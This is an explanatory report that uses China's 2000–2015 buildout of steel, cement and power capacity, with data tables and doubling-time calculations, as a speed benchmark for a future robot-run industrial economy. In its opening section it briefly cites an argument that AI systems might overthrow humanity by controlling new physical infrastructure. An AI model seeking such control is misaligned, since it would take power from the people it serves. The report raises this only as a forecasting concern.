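# China's industrial buildout of 2000 to 2015 as a speed benchmark for a robot economy

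## What is being compared, and how is a doubling time measured?

Between 2000 and 2015 China raised its annual steel output from about 130 million tonnes to about 800 million, and it also expanded cement, coal power and solar manufacturing. The increase in steel alone equaled four-fifths of world steel output in 2000. No country had ever added so much steelmaking so quickly, which makes the episode a natural benchmark for how fast heavy industry can grow.

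A robot economy is an industrial base in which AI and robots do all the work, including building more robots and factories. No such economy exists yet, so the comparison uses China's measured expansion, carried out by people, as a benchmark for forecasts of one carried out by machines. Chinese firms had to hire and train their workers, whereas a robot economy could manufacture its workforce and expand it as it adds factories. The Chinese record shows how fast furnaces and power stations were actually built.

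Forecasters of advanced AI care about that speed because software alone does not give a country ships, missiles or electricity. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note, argues that if robot factories can build more robot factories, a country that leads in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage. New power stations and chip plants would also supply energy and computing power for AI development, and some kinds of research would have to wait until the equipment for experiments existed. The note also argues that many of the ways AI systems might overthrow humanity depend on control of new physical infrastructure, so faster building would bring that danger closer. All of this depends on the doubling time, the number of years a quantity takes to double at a given growth rate. An industry that doubles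 every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade, while one growing at the pace of Chinese steel grows a little more than threefold.

### Output and capacity

Steel statistics count crude steel. *The language of steel*, the World Steel Association's glossary, defines this as steel in its first solid state after melting. Measuring output at that stage lets statisticians count each tonne once, whether it later becomes a car door or a reinforcing bar.

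Output is what an industry produces in a year. Capacity is what its plants could produce in a year if run as designed; for power stations, it is the maximum power in gigawatts. Utilisation is output divided by capacity.

The figures of 130 and 800 million tonnes are both output, not capacity. The International Iron and Steel Institute's *Steel Statistical Yearbook 2005* (2005) gives China's crude steel output in 2000 as 127.2 million tonnes, and the US International Trade Administration's *Global Steel Report* (2016) gives 803.8 million for 2015, or 49.5% of the world total. Chinese capacity in 2015 was far larger. Mabashi's paper for the OECD's steel committee, *Recent developments in steelmaking capacity* (2018), puts it at 1,150 million tonnes, and Fenton and Tuck's chapter *Iron and Steel* in the US Geological Survey's minerals yearbook (2019) puts it at 1,162 million. Fenton and Tuck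 also put world capacity in 2000 at about 1,050 million tonnes. China's capacity in 2015 was therefore larger than the whole world's had been in 2000, and its plants ran at about 70% of that capacity.

The 70% utilisation figure is low partly because the OECD counts the maximum theoretical capacity of the equipment, with no allowance for maintenance or for metal lost during production, so no industry would reach 100% on this measure. The OECD also counts capacity at the end of the calendar year. A furnace that starts up in December therefore adds a full year's capacity but only one month's steel, which lowers measured utilisation whenever an industry is growing quickly. The Chinese figure also leaves out illegal induction furnaces, which makes the totals less reliable.

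Output and capacity can also move in opposite directions. World steel output fell by 0.3% in 2008 and by 7.8% in 2009, during the financial crisis, while world capacity grew by 5.9% in each of those years, according to the International Trade Administration. Owners can idle a furnace in a week, but they tend to finish one that is half built. *Capacity Developments in the World Steel Industry* (Sekiguchi, Otsuka and colleagues, 2016) found that between 2005 and 2014 world demand for steel grew by 4.2% a year and capacity by 6.2%. At those rates, demand doubles in about 17 years and capacity in under 12. The choice between the two measures can therefore make the industry's growth look faster or slower, even when every figure is accurate.

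The distinction between output and capacity also matters for the robot comparison. Forethought forecasts a robot doubling time, the time it takes to double the number of robots and other machines that do physical work, and tentatively puts the first such doublings at between a year and a few years. Because this measure counts equipment, its nearest counterpart in the Chinese record is steel capacity rather than steel output. The two double at the same pace only if utilisation stays constant, and across Asia and Oceania, where China dominates the totals, utilisation fell from 86.4% in 2006 to 69.7% in 2015.

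### The formula

Suppose a quantity grows at a steady rate g, so that after some number of years it equals its starting value times e^(g × years). Solving for the rate, and then asking when the quantity reaches twice its starting value, gives two lines:

g = ln(end / start) / years

doubling time = ln 2 / g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and ln 2 is about 0.693. Chinese steel output rose from 130 million to 800 million tonnes in 15 years. The ratio is 6.15 and its logarithm is 1.817. Dividing by 15 gives a growth rate of 0.121, or about 12% a year, and dividing 0.693 by 0.121 gives a doubling time of 5.7 years. With the more exact figures of 127.2 and 803.8 million tonnes, the doubling time is 5.6 years, so rounding adds about a month. Either way, output doubled a little over two and a half times in the period.

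The g in this formula is a continuously compounded rate, which is slightly lower than the year-on-year percentage that newspapers and statistical offices quote. For example, a g of 12.1% means output rises by 12.9% each year. A quoted rate r converts to g = ln(1 + r). Dividing 0.693 by 0.129 without converting gives a doubling time of 5.4 years instead of 5.7.

Mixing up output and capacity causes a larger error. Dividing China's 2015 capacity by its 2000 output raises the ratio to 9 and cuts the doubling time to 4.7 years, almost a year less than using the same measure for both years would give.

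The formula can also be used to check published growth figures. Wen (2016), in *China's Rapid Rise*, an essay published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that the output of China's village industries grew by 28% a year between 1978 and 2000, doubling every three years, for a 66-fold increase. The annual growth rate and the total increase are inconsistent. Growth of 28% a year doubles output in a little under three years, but over 22 years it multiplies output about 228 times. A 66-fold increase over the same period implies growth of about 21% a year and a doubling time of 3.6 years. Village industry grew extremely fast on either figure.

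### Choosing the window and the starting point

The formula uses only the first and last values, so the doubling time depends heavily on which start and end years the analyst chooses. Suppose, for example, that an industry's yearly output from year 0 to year 15 is 100, 107, 114, 122, 131, 140, 170, 200, 270, 310, 350, 360, 370, 380, 390 and 400.

| Window | Start | End | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
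|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period (years 0 to 15) | 100 | 400 | 9.2% | 7.5 years |
| Best five years (years 5 to 10) | 140 | 350 | 18.3% | 3.8 years |
| Best single year (years 7 to 8) | 200 | 270 | 30.0% | 2.3 years |
| Last five years (years 10 to 15) | 350 | 400 | 2.7% | 26 years |

All four rows describe the same industry, and the first two measure doublings that took place. The 2.3 years in the third row is how long a doubling would have taken if the best year, when output rose by 35%, had repeated itself. Growth then slowed, so the figure is weak evidence of what an industry can sustain. A single year's growth may also be partly a recovery from a bad year before it. World steel output rose by 15.7% in 2010, which implies a doubling time of under five years, but this followed the slump of 2009. Growth from 2008 to 2010, which includes the slump, implies a doubling time of 21 years.

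Even an ordinary choice of start year can change a doubling time. In the OECD data that Mabashi compiled, Chinese steelmaking capacity doubled every 7.3 years from the end of 2006 to 2015, but every 8.3 years from the end of 2007 to 2015. Capacity grew by about a fifth during 2007, and the later start leaves that year out. A doubling time therefore means little without its window, and two doubling times are comparable only if their windows are. The 7.3-year figure does not show that capacity grew more slowly than output, because it leaves out the first six years of the boom.

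The starting base also distorts doubling times. If an industry starts with one plant and opens another every year, its first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four, even though the pace of construction never changes. According to the OECD tables, the United Arab Emirates raised its steelmaking capacity from 0.2 to 3.0 million tonnes between 2007 and 2013, a doubling time of about a year and a half. China's doubling time over the same period was 6.6 years, but it added 518 million tonnes of capacity, about 185 times the 2.8 million that the Emirates added.

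New products nearly always start from a small base. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Forethought published its note, so a few very short doublings in their number would be unremarkable, and would be little evidence of how fast the mines, steelworks and power grids that supply their production could double. Chinese steel is a better benchmark because its base was already large. In 2000 China was the world's biggest steel producer, with 15% of world output, ahead of Japan (106.4 million tonnes) and the United States (101.8 million), and it still doubled its output more than twice.

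### China in 2000

In 2000 China had a large industrial sector but a poor population. Output per person was roughly a thousand US dollars a year at market exchange rates, even after two decades of rapid growth. Around 1980, by Wen's account, income per head had been only a third of that of sub-Saharan Africa. China made more steel than Japan but had about ten times as many people, so Japan still made about eight times as much steel per person. Wen divides China's industrialisation into three phases, led by village enterprises from 1978, by textiles and other light consumer goods from 1988, and by coal, steel, cement and machine tools from 1998, so the heavy-industry phase was two years old in 2000. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, which gave its exporters more secure access to foreign markets.

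This position allowed catch-up growth, in which a poorer country grows by adopting techniques already in use elsewhere. Steel casting is an example. The older method pours molten steel into separate moulds to make ingots, while continuous casting solidifies it as one unbroken strand, which removes a stage of work. In 1995 Chinese mills still cast 51% of their steel as ingots, while Japanese mills cast under 4%. The Chinese share fell to 12% by 2000 and 4% by 2004, according to the International Iron and Steel Institute's tables. Foreign mills had developed continuous casting and shown it was profitable years earlier, so Chinese engineers did not have to.

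## How fast did China's steel and cement industries grow, and can the figures be trusted?

China's crude steel output rose every year from 2000 to 2014 and fell in 2015. The figures below for 2000 to 2004 come from the International Iron and Steel Institute, renamed the World Steel Association in 2008. The 2005 figure comes from *World Steel in Figures* (2007). The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, compiled the association's figures for 2006 to 2013. The 2014 figure comes from China's statistics bureau, and the 2015 figure from the International Trade Administration.

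| Year | Output (million tonnes) | Change on previous year | Growth | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 127.2 | | | 15.0% |
| 2001 | 150.9 | +23.7 | 18.6% | 17.7% |
| 2002 | 182.2 | +31.3 | 20.8% | 20.2% |
| 2003 | 222.4 | +40.2 | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| 2004 | 272.5 | +50.0 | 22.5% | 25.7% |
| 2005 | 355.8 | +83.3 | 30.6% | 31.0% |
| 2006 | 421.0 | +65.2 | 18.3% | 33.8% |
| 2007 | 489.7 | +68.7 | 16.3% | 36.3% |
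| 2008 | 512.3 | +22.6 | 4.6% | 38.1% |
| 2009 | 577.1 | +64.7 | 12.6% | 46.5% |
| 2010 | 638.7 | +61.7 | 10.7% | 44.5% |
| 2011 | 702.0 | +63.2 | 9.9% | 45.6% |
| 2012 | 716.5 | +14.6 | 2.1% | 46.7% |
| 2013 | 779.0 | +62.5 | 8.7% | 48.5% |
| 2014 | about 823 | about +10 | 1.2% | 49.1% |
| 2015 | 803.8 | about −19 | −2.3% | 49.5% |

In the 2014 row, output of 823 million tonnes is 44 million more than the 779 million for 2013, but the growth rate of 1.2% implies a rise of only about 10 million. That rate is the bureau's own, as reported in World Cement's *China*, a trade-press report. It implies that 2013 output was about 813 million tonnes, so statisticians had by then raised the 2013 figure by about 34 million tonnes, or 4%, which is about as much steel as Brazil makes in a year.

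The growth rate rose every year from 2001 to 2005, even as the base grew, so Chinese firms were either adding more new capacity each year or running their plants harder. Growth after 2007 was slower and much less regular.

| Window | Ratio of end to start | Growth rate g | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2015 | 6.32 | 12.3% | 5.6 years |
| 2000 to 2007 | 3.85 | 19.3% | 3.6 years |
| 2007 to 2015 | 1.64 | 6.2% | 11.2 years |
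| 2004 to 2005 | 1.31 | 26.7% | 2.6 years |

The average doubling time of 5.6 years therefore combines two quite different periods. Output first doubled, from 127 to 254 million tonnes, in about three years and eight months. The next doubling took a little over four years and ended in 2008. The third took until about 2020, and output has since fallen back below that level.

### The fastest year

Over the whole period, Chinese steel output grew by an average of 45 million tonnes a year. The largest increase in the table is 83 million tonnes, in 2005, which was more than the 66 million tonnes that Russia, then the world's fourth-largest producer, made in all of 2004.

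That 83 million tonne increase for 2005 is probably too high. The 2004 figure dates from October 2005 and the 2005 figure from September 2007, and Chinese statisticians tended to raise their early figures later. SteelOrbis' *China's crude steel output in 2010 totals 626.65 million mt* (2011) gives the bureau's first count for 2010, which is 12 million tonnes below the later one. *World Crude Steel Production Tops 2005 Benchmark* (2007), from AIST, an American association of steel engineers, gives a first count for 2006 of 418.8 million tonnes, about 2 million below the figure in the table. If the 2004 figure was 4% too low, as the first 2013 figure was, output in 2004 was about 283 million tonnes, and the 2005 increase was about 72 million tonnes, or 26%. At that rate, output would double in three years instead of 2.6.

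Pig iron, the metal that comes out of a blast furnace, gives a partial check on the steel figures, because most Chinese steel is made from it but mills record the two separately. According to the monthly tables of the International Iron and Steel Institute, Chinese furnaces made 159 million tonnes of pig iron between January and August 2004 and 210 million in the same months of 2005, an increase of 32%. Either the 2005 surge was real or the same firms inflated both sets of returns. An estimate of 26% to 31% for steel growth that year seems safe.

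The year 2013 is another candidate for the largest addition, because its revised figure of 813 million tonnes is 97 million above the 2012 figure in the table. But the mills that statisticians added to the 2013 count had presumably been running in 2012 too, so the 2012 figure is probably too low and much of the 97 million comes from a change in counting. Single-year records can mislead in this way because one year's growth can include several years of corrections.

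### Steelmaking capacity

According to Mabashi's OECD data, China's annual steelmaking capacity was about 490 million tonnes at the end of 2006, 590 million at the end of 2007, 1,110 million at the end of 2013 and 1,150 million at the end of 2015. China added about 100 million tonnes of capacity in 2007, enough to make about as much steel as the United States made in 2000. It added an average of 86 million tonnes a year from 2008 to 2013, but only about 20 million a year in 2014 and 2015. Fenton and Tuck put the net addition in 2016 at 3 million tonnes.

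Capacity in 2000 is harder to pin down, but a range can be estimated from output. If every Chinese mill had run at full capacity that year, capacity would have been 127 million tonnes and would then have doubled every 4.7 years. If mills had run at 70%, as they did in 2015, it would have been 182 million tonnes and doubled every 5.6 years. The true figure is probably between these, since output was about 86% of capacity in 2006. Assuming 85% utilisation in 2000, capacity was 150 million tonnes and doubled every 5.1 years, so it probably grew a little faster than output. On any of these assumptions, China accounted for about three-quarters of the net capacity the world added between 2000 and 2016.

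These figures are net of closures, as the OECD's *Global steelmaking capacity reaches new highs* explains. They understate construction in China, where firms were tearing down small old furnaces while building large new ones. Gross additions better measure how fast people can build steelworks, and China's were larger than the 86 million tonnes a year above.

Capacity figures are also less certain than output figures. Taking 10% off the OECD's theoretical maximum for maintenance and metal losses would raise China's 2015 utilisation from 70% to 78% with the same output. Statisticians have to decide when an idle mill has closed for good. SteelOrbis' *OECD Steel Committee* reports that the OECD cut its estimate of world capacity in 2016 from 2.38 to 2.36 billion tonnes after it learned of closures it had missed, and that information on investment and closures was still incomplete. Chinese owners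 had reasons to distort the figures. A firm without a building permit would hide a new furnace, while a firm ordered to cut capacity would offer to close one that had been idle for years.

### Cement

China's output of cement, the powder that binds sand and gravel into concrete, rose from about 600 million tonnes in 2000 to 1,360 million in 2007 and 2,360 million in 2015, according to the country's statistics bureau. Output peaked in 2014 at 2,480 million tonnes, according to World Cement.

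| Window | Start (million tonnes) | End (million tonnes) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2015 | about 600 | about 2,360 | 7.6 years |
| 2000 to 2014 | about 600 | 2,480 | 6.8 years |
| 2000 to 2007 | about 600 | about 1,360 | 5.9 years |

Cement output grew more slowly and more evenly than steel output. Its fastest year was 2003, when it rose by about 19%, a rate that would double output in four years. The largest addition came in 2010, when output rose by about 240 million tonnes to 1,880 million. Output doubled twice between 2000 and 2013, and the second doubling took only about a year longer than the first. Steel's growth slowed much more between the early and late years.

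Our World in Data's *Global cement production has plateaued over the last decade*, using US Geological Survey figures, shows that world output doubled from 2 to 4 billion tonnes between 2003 and 2013. China accounted for more than three-quarters of that increase. World output then stayed near 4 billion tonnes.

The US Geological Survey (USGS) reports figures for China that agree closely with the bureau's, but this is weak evidence that the figures are accurate, because the USGS takes much of its information about China from the bureau. Its *Minerals Yearbook—2014*, for instance, cites the bureau for its account of the country's mineral industries. An independent estimate is better evidence, and there is one in the history of a famous statistic.

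### Did China use more cement in three years than America did in a century?

In 2014, Bill Gates popularized the claim that China used 6.6 billion tonnes of cement from 2011 to 2013, more than the 4.5 billion the United States used from 1901 to 2000. Business Insider's *China Used More Cement In The Last Three Years Than The US* traces the claim from him to Vaclav Smil, a historian of energy and materials. Forbes' *China Used More Concrete In 3 Years Than The U.S. Used* repeated the figures but called the material concrete. Cement makes up only about 10% to 15% of concrete by weight, so 6.6 billion tonnes of concrete would contain less than a billion tonnes of cement.

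In March 2015 the Washington Post checked the claim that China had used more cement in three years than the United States used in the twentieth century. Ana Swanson's article, *How China used more cement in 3 years than the U.S. did* (2015), cites the *International Cement Review*, a London trade publication, for Chinese consumption of about 6.4 billion tonnes in 2011 to 2013. The United States used about 4.4 billion tonnes over the century. Her figures appear in Investing in Chinese Stocks' *China Used More Cement in 3 Years than USA Used in 100* (2015). Hendrik van Oss, the US Geological Survey's cement specialist, told her that Chinese use in 2010 to 2012 was about 140% of the American total. Swanson notes that the comparison is surprising even for a country with more than four times as many people, because Americans built almost all of their roads and bridges in the twentieth century.

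The claim therefore holds, with a margin of 40% to 45%. It also holds on the bureau's production figures, which total about 6.7 billion tonnes for 2011 to 2013. Production is a fair stand-in for consumption because cement is heavy and cheap, and China exports very little. The trade publication's total is about 5% lower than the bureau's, which gives a rough idea of how much outside and official counts can differ.

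Ritchie, in *China uses as much cement in two years as the US did*, used US Geological Survey data to show that the United States consumed 4.4 billion tonnes of cement from 1900 to 1999 and produced 4.2 billion. China produced 4.9 billion tonnes in two years, with 2.4 billion in 2020 and 2.5 billion in 2021. She concluded that the popular version of this comparison had come to understate China's pace.

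The comparison doesn't account for population. China's 6.4 billion tonnes came to a little under 5 tonnes per person. The United States, with an average population of about 165 million, used about 27 tonnes per person over the twentieth century.

The other is the content of the cement. Kilns produce clinker, hard lumps of fired limestone and clay, and mills grind it into cement along with cheaper materials such as slag and coal ash. American cement in the last century was more than 90% clinker, while Chinese cement in the early 2010s was only about 60%. On those rough shares, China used slightly under 4 billion tonnes of clinker in the three years, nearly the same as the slightly over 4 billion the United States used in the century. Clinker is the better measure for forecasting how fast kilns can multiply.

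### Reasons to doubt the figures

An earlier Chinese attempt to double steel output quickly produced misleading statistics. In 1958, at the start of the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's government set out to double output within the year, from 5.35 million tonnes to 10.7 million. Tens of millions of peasants and office workers built small clay furnaces in villages and courtyards, and many fed them with cooking pots and tools. Local officials, who risked their careers if they missed a quota, reported success, and the government announced 11.08 million tonnes. It later counted only about 8 million tonnes of that as usable steel. Much of the rest was brittle, impure metal that factories could not use. The announced figure implied a doubling time of just under a year, while the usable steel implied 1.7 years. The campaign also pulled farmers off the land during the harvest and contributed to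 the famine that followed.

Local officials had a motive to exaggerate output during the buildout. The Communist Party promoted them partly on economic growth, and their own offices collected the data. For years the provinces' reported outputs added up to more than the national total. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a steelmaking province in the north-east, admitted that local governments there had faked their fiscal figures between 2011 and 2014. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and three co-authors re-estimated Chinese output using value-added tax receipts, which are costly to inflate because somebody has to pay the tax. In 2019 they concluded that official GDP growth from 2008 to 2016 was about 1.7 percentage points a year too high.

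That finding concerns the money value of output, which depends on prices and judgements about how much value each firm added. Steel tonnage is harder to fake, because each tonne needs ore, coal, electricity, transport and a buyer. From 2012 the bureau also had large firms file their returns online, directly to Beijing, which gave local officials less opportunity to alter them.

For steel, unreported output may have been the larger problem. Small Chinese firms made reinforcing bar for buildings in induction furnaces, which melt scrap with an electric current. These furnaces are small and cheap, but they cannot remove impurities such as phosphorus and sulphur, so the steel may be weak. The government banned the practice, which gave the owners a strong reason to leave their steel out of official returns. In the first half of 2017 the authorities finally enforced the ban and announced that they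 had closed about 140 million tonnes of this capacity.

No one knows how much steel those furnaces made. If they had run at 30% to 60% of capacity in 2015, they would have made roughly 40 to 85 million tonnes, or 5% to 10% on top of the official total. After they closed, builders who had bought illegal bar switched to licensed mills, whose output the bureau does count. The official figures therefore probably overstate growth in 2017, because some of the recorded increase replaced steel that had gone uncounted.

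Something similar had already happened with coal. In 2001 the economist Thomas Rawski noticed that official GDP had grown by about a quarter between 1997 and 2000 while official energy use had fallen by about an eighth, and he concluded that officials were exaggerating growth. Years later the bureau found that many small mines had kept operating after they were supposedly closed, and it substantially raised its coal figures for the period. Rawski may still have been partly right about GDP, but the energy figures he compared it with were wrong.

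### Checking steel against physical quantities

According to a leaked American cable, Li Keqiang, who then ran Liaoning province and later became premier, told the US ambassador in 2007 that provincial GDP figures were "man-made" and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. Researchers have since built indices from those three series. Steel output can be checked more directly, because furnaces need a fairly predictable amount of ore.

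China used 1.77 tonnes of iron ore per tonne of iron it reported making in 2024, the same ratio as the rest of the world, according to figures in the World Steel Association's *World Steel in Figures 2026* (2026). It used 1,513.7 million tonnes of ore, with its low-grade domestic ore converted to the world's average iron content, and reported 852.9 million tonnes of iron. Nearly all of that was pig iron from blast furnaces, and the rest was direct reduced iron, which plants make from ore without melting it. The rest of the world used 1,039.9 million tonnes of ore to make 586.3 million tonnes of iron. If Chinese mills had reported 10% more iron than they made, China's ratio would have been about 1.61.

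Imported ore made up 82% of the Chinese total, and exporting countries keep their own records of it, which Chinese officials cannot alter. The other 18% was domestic ore, and adjusting it for iron content leaves room for judgement. The test would also miss most induction-furnace steel, because those furnaces melt scrap.

A rougher version of the test covers the boom years. Chinese customs recorded about 70 million tonnes of iron ore imports in 2000 and about 950 million in 2015. At 1.77 tonnes of ore per tonne of iron, the extra 880 million tonnes would make about 500 million tonnes of iron. Reported pig iron output rose by about 560 million tonnes over the same years, and additional domestic ore could account for the difference. If the reported iron output had been greatly inflated, much of the imported ore would have been left unused.

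Pig iron figures also show that steel output slightly overstates the growth of the heavier part of the industry. Between 2000 and 2004, the doubling time was 3.6 years for reported steel output and 4.2 years for pig iron. China made 1.03 tonnes of pig iron per tonne of steel in 2000 and 0.92 in 2004. Some of the early growth in steel came from using more scrap and wasting less iron, which required no new blast furnaces.

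### How much the doubts matter

The doubling time depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the first and last figures, so small errors in either one change it only modestly. For 2000 to 2015 that logarithm is 1.84. If the 2000 figure is 5% too low and the 2015 figure 5% too high, growth is overstated. Correcting both errors lowers the logarithm by ln(1.05 / 0.95), or 0.10, and lengthens the doubling time from 5.6 to 6.0 years. If both errors run the other way, correcting them shortens it to 5.3 years.

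| Window | As reported | 5% error at each end | 10% error at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2015 | 5.6 years | 5.3 to 6.0 | 5.1 to 6.3 |
| 2000 to 2007 | 3.6 years | 3.4 to 3.9 | 3.1 to 4.2 |
| 2004 to 2005 | 2.6 years | 1.9 to 4.2 | 1.5 to 10.5 |

The same errors distort a short window far more, because the formula spreads them over fewer years. The bottom row somewhat exaggerates the problem, since a mill that leaves steel out of its return one year will usually leave it out the next, and errors in the same direction largely cancel. Even so, a forecaster should treat the 3.6-year doubling time for 2000 to 2007 as accurate to within a few months, and the fastest single year as little more than evidence that growth above 25% is possible on a base of almost 300 million tonnes.

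Counting steel from induction furnaces hardly changes the long-run doubling time. If they made 80 million tonnes in 2015 and none in 2000, the doubling time falls to 5.4 years, and if they made some in 2000, it rises back towards 5.6. For the doubling time to be seven years, Chinese mills would have to have made only about 560 million tonnes in 2015, almost 30% less than the official figure, which is very hard to believe given the ore imports. A doubling time of four and a half years would require about 1,280 million tonnes in 2015, more than the country's recorded capacity.

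The cement figures are less certain because kilns run mostly on domestic limestone and coal, so there are no foreign export records to check them against. If the output figures for 2000 and 2015 are each off by up to 10%, cement's doubling time over the period was between 6.6 and 8.9 years. This whole range is above the corresponding range for steel, so cement probably did grow more slowly.

### The latest figures

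According to the World Steel Association, China made 960.8 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025, which was 52% of the world total and 4.4% less than the 1,005.1 million it made in 2024. Chinese buyers used 7.1% less finished steel than the year before, and mills exported part of the difference. Based on OECD figures, capacity was about 1.1 billion tonnes in 2025, after a net fall of 11 million since 2021, so Chinese mills now run much closer to full capacity than they did in 2015.

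Output has kept falling in 2026, as construction remains weak. Shanghai Metals Market's *China's January-September crude steel production at 724.77 million mt* (2026) reports the bureau's count, which is down 2.9% from the same months of 2025. American Machinist's *Global Steel Output is Flatlining* (2026) puts the count through October at 795.6 million tonnes, down 2.8%. If output falls by 2.8% over the full year, it will total about 934 million tonnes.

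Cement output has fallen much further. It was about 1.7 billion tonnes in 2025, roughly 30% below the 2014 peak, and a recovery in 2026 seems unlikely given the construction slump. At the 2025 rate, China would produce 3.4 billion tonnes in two years and 5.1 billion in three, so the comparison with twentieth-century America still holds over the original three years but no longer over the two years in Ritchie's version.

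## How fast did China build power stations?

Steelworks and cement plants need electricity as well as coal. China's generating capacity grew more slowly than its steel industry, from 319 gigawatts (GW) in 2000 to 1,525 GW in 2015, and yearly generation rose from 1,369 terawatt-hours (TWh) to 5,740 TWh. Capacity is the maximum rate at which power stations can deliver electricity, and a large coal-fired unit delivers 0.3 to 1 GW at full power. A terawatt-hour is what 1 GW produces in 1,000 hours.

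The China Electricity Council, the power companies' association, compiled the figures below. They come from the unofficial translation in China Energy Portal's *2015 detailed electricity statistics*. Running hours are how many hours a year the average station would have to run at full power to produce its actual output. A year has 8,760 hours, so 4,380 running hours means 50% utilisation.

| Year | Total capacity (GW) | Thermal capacity (GW) | Total generation (TWh) | Thermal generation (TWh) | Running hours |
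|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 319 | 238 | 1,369 | 1,108 | 4,517 |
| 2001 | 338 | 253 | 1,484 | 1,205 | 4,588 |
| 2002 | 357 | 266 | 1,654 | 1,352 | 4,860 |
| 2003 | 391 | 290 | 1,905 | 1,579 | 5,245 |
| 2004 | 442 | 329 | 2,194 | 1,810 | 5,455 |
| 2005 | 517 | 391 | 2,498 | 2,044 | 5,425 |
| 2006 | 624 | 484 | 2,850 | 2,374 | 5,198 |
| 2007 | 718 | 556 | 3,264 | 2,721 | 5,020 |
| 2008 | 793 | 603 | 3,451 | 2,803 | 4,648 |
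| 2009 | 874 | 651 | 3,681 | 3,012 | 4,546 |
| 2010 | 966 | 710 | 4,228 | 3,417 | 4,650 |
| 2011 | 1,063 | 768 | 4,731 | 3,900 | 4,730 |
| 2012 | 1,147 | 820 | 4,987 | 3,926 | 4,579 |
| 2013 | 1,258 | 870 | 5,372 | 4,222 | 4,521 |
| 2014 | 1,379 | 932 | 5,680 | 4,303 | 4,348 |
| 2015 | 1,525 | 1,006 | 5,740 | 4,231 | 3,988 |

Thermal stations burn coal, gas, oil or waste. The Council's long series does not separate coal from the other fuels, but in 2015 coal made up 900 GW (90%) of thermal capacity and 3,898 TWh (92%) of thermal generation, so the thermal columns are a fair guide to coal.

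| Doubling time | 2000 to 2015 | 2000 to 2007 | Best five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capacity | 6.6 years | 6.0 years | 4.9 years (2003 to 2008) |
| Thermal capacity | 7.2 years | 5.7 years | 4.7 years (2002 to 2007) |
| Total generation | 7.3 years | 5.6 years | 5.1 years (2002 to 2007) |
| Thermal generation | 7.8 years | 5.4 years | 5.0 years (2002 to 2007) |

Steel output doubled every 5.6 years over the whole period and every 3.6 years from 2000 to 2007, so power grew more slowly than steel in both periods.

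Capacity and generation have different doubling times because stations' running hours changed. Between 2000 and 2004, generation grew by 60% and capacity by only 39%, because stations ran about a fifth longer. From 2004 to 2015, capacity grew 3.4-fold and generation 2.6-fold, as new stations opened faster than demand grew. Capacity has the shorter doubling time over the full 15 years, when hours fell by 12%, but generation has the shorter one in the years to 2007, when existing stations ran for more hours.

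Other counts of generation are similar. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Electricity Balance Sheet* gives 1,356 TWh for 2000, and Enerdata, an energy data firm, reports the bureau's first count for 2015 as 5,618 TWh. That count implies that generation fell slightly from 2014, while the Council's figures show a slight rise, but in both series generation doubled every 7.3 years on average over the 15 years.

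A larger flaw in the capacity series is that in 2014 and 2015 it rose by about 50 GW more than new stations minus closures can explain, partly because the Council began to count Shandong Weiqiao, an industrial group with its own power plants. Without those 50 GW, the doubling time is 6.8 years.

Between 2000 and 2015, China added about as much annual electricity generation as the United States had in 2015. China's generation rose by 4,371 TWh, which is 1.07 times what American power stations generated in 2015 (about 4,080 TWh). Chinese figures include the electricity that stations use themselves, while American figures leave it out. After subtracting it, the increase is about 4,170 TWh, or 1.02 times the American total.

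### Did China open two coal plants a week?

In June 2007, the USC US-China Institute's *China leads in coal production and consumption* reported that China was adding two 500-megawatt coal plants every week. That would be 52 GW a year, but China Energy Portal's *2007 & 2006 detailed electricity statistics* shows 104.2 GW of new capacity in 2006, of which 92.1 GW was thermal. The table combines these figures with those in the portal's *2008 detailed electricity statistics*, *2013 detailed electricity statistics* and *2015 detailed electricity statistics*.

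| Year | New capacity (GW) | Of which thermal (GW) | Thermal capacity per week (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 104.2 | 92.1 | 1.8 |
| 2007 | 101.9 | 83.6 | 1.6 |
| 2008 | 92.0 | 65.5 | 1.3 |
| 2012 | 83.2 | 52.4 | 1.0 |
| 2013 | 102.2 | 41.8 | 0.8 |
| 2014 | 104.4 | 47.9 | 0.9 |
| 2015 | 131.8 | 66.8 | 1.3 |

The total peaked in 2015, when wind, solar, hydro and nuclear made up half of it. Thermal construction peaked in 2006, at the equivalent of three and a half 500 MW units a week, and fell to about one and a half in 2013. The saying understates the peak if "plant" means a generating unit. Most stations have two or more units, so China opened fewer stations than units. If every station had two 600 MW units, the 2006 figure comes to one and a half stations a week.

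These are gross figures. Chinese firms also closed 23.4 GW of capacity in 2007, mostly small old coal units. The number of thermal units of 6 MW and above fell by 232 that year, while their combined capacity rose by 66 GW.

*Greener Plants Grayer Skies*, an MIT study from about 2008, put the pace at three or four 500 MW plants a week over the previous three years, which fits the Council's figures for stations of all kinds. The study also claimed that China had built in under a decade what took the United States most of a century. That was premature, because China had added about 400 GW between 2000 and 2007, while American capacity was about 1,075 GW. China's additions since 2000 did not reach the American total until 2015.

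Later versions of the saying count different things. *China's Continuing Green Shift in the Electric Power Sector* estimates that China added more than two 1 GW stations a week in 2016, but its total of 125 GW covers every kind of station. New coal capacity that year was 38.7 GW, or about 0.7 GW a week, according to China Energy Portal's *2016 detailed electricity statistics updated*. *China permits two new coal power plants per week in 2022* (2023), a briefing by the research group CREA, counts permits, which are only the start of a project.

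### How Chinese firms built them

Chinese firms mostly built coal units in a few standard sizes of about 300, 600 and 1,000 MW, so engineers could reuse designs and factories could keep making the same parts. By the end of 2014, units of 300 MW or more made up 77.7% of thermal capacity, and those of 600 MW or more made up 41.5%, according to a researcher at the International Energy Agency's Clean Coal Centre quoted in Power Magazine. Larger units with hotter steam also burn less coal per kilowatt-hour. Chinese stations burned 392 grams of standard coal for each kilowatt-hour they supplied in 2000, and 315 grams in 2015.

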